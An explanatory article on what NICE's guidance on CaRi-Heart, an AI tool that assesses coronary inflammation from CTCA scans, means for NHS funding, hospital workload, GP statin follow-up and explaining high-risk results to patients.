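In a notice attached to its 2023 guidance on CaRi-Heart, NICE said that health professionals should take the guidance fully into account but remain responsible for decisions about each patient. Commissioners and hospitals "have a responsibility to implement the guidance, in their local context", and hospitals should have a system for authorising and monitoring new devices. If the same terms apply to the new guidance, a hospital should have a good reason for not offering CaRi-Heart, but waiting until next year's budget would not break a legal deadline.

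The NHS has sometimes gone further for medical devices. The MedTech Funding Mandate, which NHS England launched in 2021, requires commissioners to pay for selected products that NICE has recommended. HeartFlow, the other software that analyses CTCA scans, was among the first. To qualify, a product had to save the NHS money within a few years. CaRi-Heart would be unlikely to meet that condition, because in the published model it never saves as much as it costs.

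In its 10 Year Health Plan of July 2025, the government promised to extend the funding requirement for medicines to some devices, diagnostic tests and digital products. Unless the government applies such a requirement to CaRi-Heart, access will probably depend on where patients live. The five trusts in the NHS England pilot already have the necessary contracts and computer links, but other trusts will have to find the money and set up the service. The Oxford centre says only that the decision "paves the way" for a roll-out across England.

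NICE makes its HealthTech recommendations for the NHS in England, although the title of Caristo's press release refers to the whole UK. The governments of Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland decide how NICE guidance applies there. Health Technology Wales and the Scottish Health Technologies Group also assess devices and tests for their own countries. The December decision therefore gives a patient in Cardiff or Glasgow no automatic right to the test, although a private clinic can offer it anywhere in the UK.

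### What hospitals and GPs will have to do

CaRi-Heart needs no extra scan, so it should be easier to introduce than a new machine. The practical work begins after the scan. According to the scope, clinical experts and Caristo expected staff to need little training.

Patients can have CaRi-Heart only if they can have a CTCA scan, and some hospitals lack scanners or enough appointments. NICE warned in 2025 that this could make access to the test unequal. People in deprived areas have more heart disease, so the inequality would be worst if their local hospitals also had the longest waits.

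Each hospital needs a secure connection to Caristo, permission to share patients' data and enough IT staff to keep the system running. Caristo can return the report to the hospital's image archive or as a PDF. GPs usually don't see the image archive, so the clinic also has to put the result and its advice in the discharge letter.

Caristo's 48-hour turnaround limit will be harder to meet as more hospitals join. If a fifth of England's scans went to the company, its operators would have to check about 164 scans a day, whereas the NHS England pilot has included just over 1,600 people in total.

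Even a report that arrives on time may come after the clinic has told the patient that the scan was clear. The clinic then has to delay its letter to the GP or send a second one with a different message. Delaying the letter is probably safer for most patients without a serious narrowing, because starting a statin two days later makes almost no difference.

A doctor has to read each report, compare it with the CTCA and decide what to do. Assuming this takes ten minutes, 300,000 reports a year would need 50,000 hours, equivalent to about 30 full-time doctors. Patients with high scores would often need longer.

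Clinics also need to agree on what each result means for treatment. The pilot sites shared an algorithm, and NICE expects that other hospitals may need local protocols. Without one, two patients with the same score could get different drugs at neighbouring hospitals. The choice of drugs also affects the cost. In 2023 the committee's clinical experts discussed PCSK9 inhibitors and inclisiran, injected drugs that lower cholesterol, but wanted better evidence before doctors used such expensive treatments for these patients.

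If CaRi-Heart reports led doctors across England to start 24% of patients on a statin, as in the survey of four trusts, about 72,000 people a year would start one. Each would need a blood test after two to three months and a regular review, usually at their GP practice. England has roughly 6,000 practices, so each practice would gain about 12 of these patients a year. That is manageable at first, but people take statins for decades, so a practice could have more than 100 such patients after ten years.

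### Explaining a high result to a patient

Many people will learn from the report that they are at high risk just after a scan has shown no serious narrowing. In 2023 the committee's clinical experts said doctors are used to explaining such results, but the experts NICE consulted for the 2026 scope warned that people interpret the same risk in very different ways.

The labels make this harder. The 58-year-old man in the earlier example is in the very-high-risk class because of the inflammation percentile for one artery, although his AI-Risk is only 6%. Going by the report, his doctor could correctly tell him that he is at very high risk. But he would learn how large the risk is only if the doctor also said that about 94 of every 100 people with his result will not die of heart disease in the next eight years.

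He may also have seen the headlines about predicting heart attacks and mistake the 6% for his chance of having one, so the doctor would need to correct that. The doctor should also explain how much a statin could help. If it cut his risk by a quarter, from 6% to 4.5%, about 67 people like him would have to take it for one to avoid a cardiac death in that time.

Some people in the low or medium class still die of heart disease, so a patient who already takes a statin because of a high QRISK3 score should not stop taking it just because the CaRi-Heart result is low.

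NICE expects some people to need extra help to understand the report, including those with learning disabilities, sensory or cognitive impairments, limited health literacy or difficulty with English. A letter that gives only a percentile and a risk class could confuse almost anyone.

Clinics will need to decide how to respond to patients who want a repeat scan to see whether treatment has worked. NICE warned that there may be no medical reason for one. The result could also mislead patients, because it is unclear how much a person's score varies between scans when nothing in the artery has changed.

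**Insurance and work.** Some patients have practical reasons to worry about a recorded risk, such as pilots, who need a medical certificate to fly. UK insurers have agreed to limit their use of predictive genetic tests, but the agreement does not cover CaRi-Heart, which is not a genetic test. An insurer that asks about heart tests or requests medical records could therefore learn of the result. Patients cannot easily weigh this up once the scan has been analysed, so the best time to tell them is before the hospital sends it to Caristo. This may be difficult if hospitals send every scan automatically.
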